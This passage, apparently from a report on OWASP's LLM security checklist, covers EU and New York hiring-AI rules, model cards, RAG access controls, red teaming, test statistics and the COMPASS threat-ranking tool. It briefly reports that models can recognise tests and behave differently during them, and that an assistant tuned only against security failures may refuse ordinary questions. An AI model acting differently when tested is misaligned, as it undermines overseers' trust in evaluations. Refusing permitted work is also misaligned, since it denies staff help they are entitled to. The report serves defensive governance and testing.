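The EU delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. The delay gives deployers more time, and an exemption for older systems may give some of them much more. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the rules start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, selling one unit before the rules start also exempts later units of the same type and model. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply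 by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that the 2030 deadline applies to any AI system used by public authorities, but the adopted text limits it to high-risk ones.

### Canada and the US agencies

The checklist's regulatory introduction is also out of date on Canada. It says that Canada had only a voluntary code for generative AI but that its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would bring stronger requirements. The Act was part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025 when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished bills.

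The checklist also says that four US federal bodies were closely monitoring fairness in hiring: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the kind that hiring software is most likely to create.

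Employers would be unwise to relax because of this order. It didn't repeal the federal ban on disparate impact in employment, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states and cities have their own rules.

### Buying a CV-screening tool

Suppose the insurer wants a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for jobs in Dublin and New York City. The checklist gives it these questions for the vendor, and tells it to write down most of the answers:

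- How did the vendor train the model, how does it monitor it, and what has it corrected to avoid discrimination and bias?
- What accommodation does it offer, for example to applicants with disabilities?
- Does it collect confidential data, and how does it store and delete data?
- How does it control any facial recognition or video analysis?
- Does it comply with the AI laws that apply?

A vendor could answer all of these questions without giving any figures. The insurer should also ask for test results broken down by group and the date the vendor first sold this version in the EU. It should then test the tool on its own past applications, because a model that works fairly for software engineers may not work fairly for claims handlers.

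In Dublin, the tool would count as high-risk. The European Commission gives an almost identical example, a system that scores CVs and produces a ranking, such as a "top 5", for recruiters who can override it. That system is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, also warns employers that adding a "human in the loop" does not by itself change the classification.

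Simpler tools can carry fewer legal duties. The Commission's examples include software that organizes the information in CVs into a searchable database and software that only schedules interviews. If the insurer's real problem is that recruiters can't find anything, a searchable database would solve it. This is a good reason to finish the business case before talking to vendors.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion for jobs in the city. Dunn described it much too broadly to ITSPmagazine, as an annual audit for anyone "doing business in the state of New York". The law does not cover a Buffalo company with no jobs in the city, or a Manhattan company that uses AI only to write advertisements.

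The two sets of rules add different things to the checklist:

| Subject | Checklist | EU AI Act, from December 2, 2027 | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Ask the vendor how it avoids bias | Use relevant and representative input data, where the employer controls the data | Get an independent bias audit no more than a year before use |
| Applicants | Ask about accommodation | Tell them that a high-risk system helps to decide about them | Give notice ten business days ahead, with instructions for requesting an alternative process or accommodation |
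| Oversight | Assign responsibility for AI risk | Appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the tool | No equivalent |
| Records | Document the vendor's answers | Keep the tool's logs for at least six months | Publish a summary of the audit |
| Faults | Track the corrections made | Stop using the tool if it appears to present a risk, and tell the vendor and the authorities | No equivalent |

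The EU duties in the table come from Article 26 of the Act. Blue Note Logic quotes the paragraph on telling applicants, which applies even when a system only assists in a decision. The insurer can't yet tell whether these duties will bind it. They won't if the vendor put the tool on the EU market before December 2, 2027 and never significantly changes its design. But vendors often update AI products, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. A contract requiring the vendor to announce such changes in advance would at least prevent a surprise. The GDPR already governs how the Dublin office handles applicants' data.

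The New York audit mostly compares selection rates. Suppose the tool recommends 150 of 500 men for interview, or 30%, and 84 of 400 women, or 21%. The auditor divides the women's rate by the highest rate, here the men's, to get an impact ratio of 0.70, and does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. The city sets no minimum ratio. But under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a general sign of adverse impact, so the insurer would be publishing a figure that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use. A first-time buyer may rely on an audit of other employers' data, and should ask the vendor for one before signing.

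Repeating the test in Dublin would be harder, since ethnicity is one of the special categories of personal data that the GDPR protects most strictly. The Omnibus helps by letting deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, which the Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do. Deployers may do this only when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymized data would be inadequate, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. They also may not pass the data to other parties under this provision, so the insurer may have to run the Dublin test itself, whereas New York requires an independent auditor.

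## How should an organization check the AI models it uses?

A bias audit, like the one New York City requires for the insurer's CV-screening tool, tests for one kind of failure in one kind of system. Dunn's checklist covers more general checks, with eight items in four areas. They range from reading what a developer has published about its model to deliberately attacking the finished system.

### Model cards and risk cards

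A model card is a standard document describing a model's design, intended use, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, while at Google. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later built it into its model pages. According to the checklist, a card includes:

- Model details: its name, version, type and intended use.
- Architecture: how the developer structured it, such as the number and type of layers.
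- Training data and methods: the size and sources of the data, and how the developer prepared and used it.
- Performance: accuracy and similar measures, sometimes broken down for different parts of the data.
- Biases and limitations: for example, unbalanced training data or tasks the model does badly.
- Responsible AI considerations: privacy, fairness and effects on society, sometimes with advice on further testing.

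A risk card describes a harm that a model may cause and who may suffer it. Leon Derczynski and colleagues introduced risk cards in 2023. In their version, each card covers one risk and can apply to many models. The checklist instead treats the risk card as a companion to the model card, written by the same developer, and recommends reading it "if available". An organization that finds none could write its own, since it knows who will rely on the system. The insurer's first card might describe a customer who loses a claim because the staff assistant quoted the wrong deadline.

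The checklist has three items on this: review the model card, review any risk card, and set up a process to track and maintain the cards for every deployed model, including those used through a third party. Tracking takes the most work. If the assistant's supplier switches to a newer model, the card in the insurer's files describes a model its staff no longer use. As with the CV-screening tool, the insurer needs the supplier to tell it about such changes.

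Developers write the cards, so an organization can learn only what they choose to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about their data, models and effects. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies, but 40 is a low score by itself.

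Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which is good for a buyer like the insurer. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without being good at the task.

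Cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a similar weakness. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 75% had anything specifically about safety. Often this was a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without an explanation of how the developer had tested it. Popular models were no better documented than others. In a separate sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that only about 60% described unsuitable uses.

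The largest developers create the opposite problem by publishing long documents. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards. A system card is usually longer than a model card and also covers safety testing and safeguards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading. Companies often ran different tests, or ran the same test under different conditions, so the results were hard to compare. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that this makes it less confident in its own results.

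The insurer's HR manager can't be expected to read all that. More realistically, the manager could check the card for four things: which version of the model it describes, which uses the developer advises against, whether the developer tested anything like answering questions from a company manual, and what has changed since the last version. If any of these is missing, the insurer should ask the supplier or run its own test.

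### Retrieval-augmented generation

Even an excellent model card won't show how well the assistant answers questions about the insurer's own rules, because the developer has never seen them. The assistant gets that material through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has three steps:

1. **Index the documents.** Software splits the staff handbook and claims manual into passages. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in a vector database.
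2. **Retrieve the relevant passages.** When an employee asks a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest match.
3. **Answer.** The model receives the question and the retrieved passages, and uses them to write a reply.

The checklist describes RAG as more efficient and transparent than fine-tuning, which it calls expensive. It also says RAG offers "continuous learning", but this is misleading because the model itself learns nothing. When HR changes the documents, later answers draw on the new text. That makes mistakes easier to correct, but HR becomes responsible for keeping the documents accurate.

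The insurer has to decide who may see each document. Unless the insurer limits everyone to what the least-privileged user may see, the retrieval software must check each person's current permissions. A fraud investigator who moves to marketing on Monday should lose access to the fraud guide that day, both in the assistant and in the original folder.

Somebody also has to approve the sources. A draft policy and the signed version may use nearly the same words, so the software could easily retrieve the wrong one. HR should keep a list of approved documents, and the assistant should show employees the passage behind each answer so they can check it.

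Updating the index is easy to neglect because the original document may be correct even when the index is out of date. The assistant answers 1,200 questions a month, or about 40 a day. If HR changes a claims deadline just after the weekly index update, the assistant could give 280 answers before the next one. If one in 20 concerns that deadline, 14 employees will get the old date. A nightly update would reduce that to about two. The insurer also has to remove the old manual from the index, or the software may keep retrieving it.

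The checklist's RAG area includes none of these decisions, although a box elsewhere covers how the organization manages user permissions. The two boxes under RAG only link to outside articles, one with examples of the method and one called *12 RAG Pain Points and Proposed Solutions*, so an organization can tick both without deciding anything about its own documents.

OWASP has since filled part of the gap with its 2025 Top 10, which added an entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. On ITSPmagazine, Dunn linked this entry to RAG systems. The concern is that people could see or manipulate data without authorization. The entry recommends databases that enforce permissions, checks on where documents come from, and logs of what the system retrieves. The Top 10 reprinted in the checklist predates this entry.

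### Who tests, when, and who receives the results

The checklist's next area is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a term from the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what people need. The insurer's assistant could pass verification because it uses only approved documents, yet fail validation because call-centre workers misunderstand its answers.

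For testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checklist recommends that organizations keep testing a model throughout its life and give executives regular figures on its functionality, security, reliability and robustness. It also calls for users, operators, subject experts and auditors to take part, as well as developers. This is sensible, since an engineer may not notice that an answer about parental leave is wrong.

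AI red teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, to find failures before attackers or users do. The checklist's red teaming area has a single box, which recommends making it "a standard practice" for models and applications. The area on implementing LLMs also recommends including red teaming in the release process and asking suppliers for audits and penetration tests regularly, not only at the start.

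Even with these additions, "standard practice" is vague. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that red-teaming methods vary widely and few standards exist. A supplier's statement that it has red-teamed a product is therefore of little use unless the supplier also gives the date, the version tested, what the testers tried to make happen and how often they succeeded.

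The checklist describes red teaming as validating that no exploitable vulnerabilities exist, which overstates what red teaming can do. But it then says that red teaming alone is not enough and recommends other checks, including algorithmic impact assessments and external audits. An impact assessment sets out whom a system affects and how it might harm them. *General controls*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange, similarly recommends analyzing the impact of AI projects, including unfairness as well as attacks on the system.

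These checks complement each other because one can catch a problem that another misses. A red team might find that no applicant can manipulate the CV-screening tool's ranking but miss that the tool recommends too few women. An impact assessment should identify the risk of that bias before the insurer buys the tool, and an external audit can measure the bias.

OWASP's *AI security testing* divides the technical work into ordinary security tests, checks on whether the model performs as intended, and tests of whether it can withstand attacks on AI. With the wider reviews added, the insurer's plan for its staff assistant might be:

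| Check | Who does it | When | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | HR and legal | Before launch and before any new use | The executive who approves the launch |
| Correct answers | HR and experienced claims handlers | Before launch, monthly, and after a model change | The assistant's owner in HR |
| Access limits and ordinary security | IT | Before launch and after permission changes | The CISO |
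| Red teaming | People who did not build the assistant | Before launch and after major changes | The CISO, with repairs assigned to IT |
| External audit | An independent specialist | When the possible harm justifies the cost | Executives and the assistant's owner |

Whoever receives the red team's results needs the authority to delay the launch. Otherwise, the insurer can still release the assistant after the red team finds a serious problem.

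### How many passes are enough?

An LLM's outputs vary, so it can pass a test by luck, and "a pass isn't necessarily a pass", as Dunn told ITSPmagazine.

If a failure occurs in 2% of attempts, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect another, the chance that 50 tests all pass is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore about 64%. With 150 tests, it is about 95%. For any failure rate *p* and number of tests *n*, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

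| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1 test | In 50 tests | In 150 tests | In 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

If the insurer runs 150 tests and they all pass, it has good evidence that the failure rate is below about 2%. But the assistant gives 1,200 answers a month, so a rate just under 2% would still mean about 24 failures a month. That may be acceptable if the failures are slightly wrong answers about expenses, but not if they reveal medical files. Even a 0.1% rate of revealing medical files is too high, and 150 tests would probably miss it.

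The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the assistant always gets parental leave wrong for part-time staff, 150 questions about holidays won't reveal it. Attackers are another problem because they choose their attempts deliberately and can keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Results also go out of date when somebody changes the data or the model. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests after such changes. It should report results to executives in a form like "no failures in 150 questions about leave, using version 3", which is more informative than a green "pass" on a dashboard.

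The organization should also count the ordinary questions that the assistant refuses to answer, because a team judged only on security failures could eliminate them by making the assistant refuse everything. Dunn noted that too many safeguards can make a system useless, and recalled a period when ChatGPT rejected many of her requests without a clear reason.

### Are the boxes specific enough?

Carnegie Mellon's Shing-hon Lau told ReversingLabs that the checklist is difficult to use because its items "differ dramatically in scale". He contrasted establishing a good culture with checking whether particular compliance requirements apply. He also said many items are hard or impossible to act on, and that more specific steps would help.

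The RAG and red-teaming boxes largely support him. An organization that has read the two RAG articles but done no red teaming can tick two of these three boxes, although it has done almost none of the work.

The RAG and red teaming boxes are hard to act on for different reasons. The RAG boxes are easy to complete, but completing them changes nothing. Red teaming could reveal a serious fault, but its box doesn't help a manager decide which systems to test, how much testing to buy or what to do with the results. A more useful red teaming box would read: "Before launch and after each model change, have someone outside the project test the system against a written list of unacceptable outcomes. Assign each failure to an owner, set a deadline and test again after the repair."

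Chris Romeo, head of the threat-modeling company Devici, told ReversingLabs that the checklist's blunt questions about threats are too easy to skip and that a short story about an attack works better. Such stories could also help with testing, since "an employee finds a colleague's salary" gives a tester a more specific case to try than "check data security".

The checklist team could have described who should do the testing and what they should produce, and left the number of tests to readers, since no single number would suit both a hospital and a small advertising agency. Dunn seems to have come to a similar view. In 2025 she told ITSPmagazine that she urges OWASP teams to make things people can use in their organizations: "don't just create something that's a bunch of words".

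### COMPASS, Dunn's tool for setting priorities

OWASP released the Threat Defense COMPASS on September 10, 2025. OWASP's *Introduction* (2025), a training page for the tool, names Dunn as its lead. COMPASS is a method that comes with a free spreadsheet, a written guide and a training video. According to OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0*, it combines threats, vulnerabilities, defences and mitigations in one dashboard. Organizations can use it to assess products they already have (such as Microsoft Copilot), AI projects they are considering, and attackers who use AI.

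The method follows the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that the US Air Force officer John Boyd developed. For the insurer, the loop might work like this:

- **Observe:** collect the inventory, test results and reports of incidents elsewhere.
- **Orient:** work out which threats apply to its own systems and how they would affect the business.
- **Decide:** choose what to deal with first.
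- **Act:** make the change, then go back to observing whether it worked.

Dunn told ITSPmagazine that the forerunner of COMPASS used business impact analysis and threat analysis. Its users set out what they know, what they don't know and what they need to find out before the next decision. According to the consultancy Elevate's *OWASP GenAI Security*, teams also gather details of the system's architecture, data flows and models. They then score each threat's impact and likelihood on separate 1-to-5 scales, which they can adapt to their needs.

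A common way to combine two such scores is to multiply them. The insurer might get these results:

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes an old claims deadline | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The assistant reveals salaries from a misfiled spreadsheet | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| A caller with a cloned voice changes a customer's bank details | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Small changes in the estimates can reorder the ranking. Raising the likelihood of the cloned voice from 2 to 3 brings its score to 15 and moves it from last place to first, yet there may be little evidence for either number. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection still heads OWASP's list, but as the title indicates, a team has few incidents from which to estimate its likelihood.

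The threat-modeling expert Adam Shostack has a more basic objection to this kind of exercise, though he was not discussing COMPASS. In *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails*, he doubts that estimating likelihood or impact is an effective way to reduce either. He told an OWASP conference in November 2025 that trying to measure and manage risk wastes time and leads to "ugly fights inside of companies", according to SC Media's *OWASP Global AppSec*.

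His warning is useful if the insurer is about to spend a week arguing over whether a threat scores a 3 or a 4, when it could move the salary spreadsheet in ten minutes. But the insurer can't fix everything at once, so it still needs a way to choose what to fix first, and rough scores are good enough to separate urgent threats from minor ones.

COMPASS addresses much of the complaint about priorities, which Hughes had also raised. It also gives teams something to fill in and a procedure to follow, which partly meets Lau's request for specific steps. It doesn't solve the problem of scale. Its scores rank threats by importance but don't show how much work each repair needs, and they don't help much with choosing between a licence review and a training course. The insurer could add a column for effort, so that quick repairs don't wait behind a large project with a slightly higher score.

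OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, from October 2026, is much more specific about red teaming than the checklist. Its eight phases run from planning to reporting and remediation, and it emphasizes findings that others can reproduce. Because an LLM's outputs vary, testers should record how often a failure occurred as well as the steps that led to it.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. When a weakness is found, compliance staff can use it to see which requirements may be relevant, instead of searching each framework separately.

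In November 2026, OWASP also published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide to AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. The guide covers access controls and testing, among other subjects. The insurer would need this kind of guidance if it let its assistant submit leave requests. Its testers would then have to check whether the assistant had booked the right dates for the right person, even when its reply looked correct.
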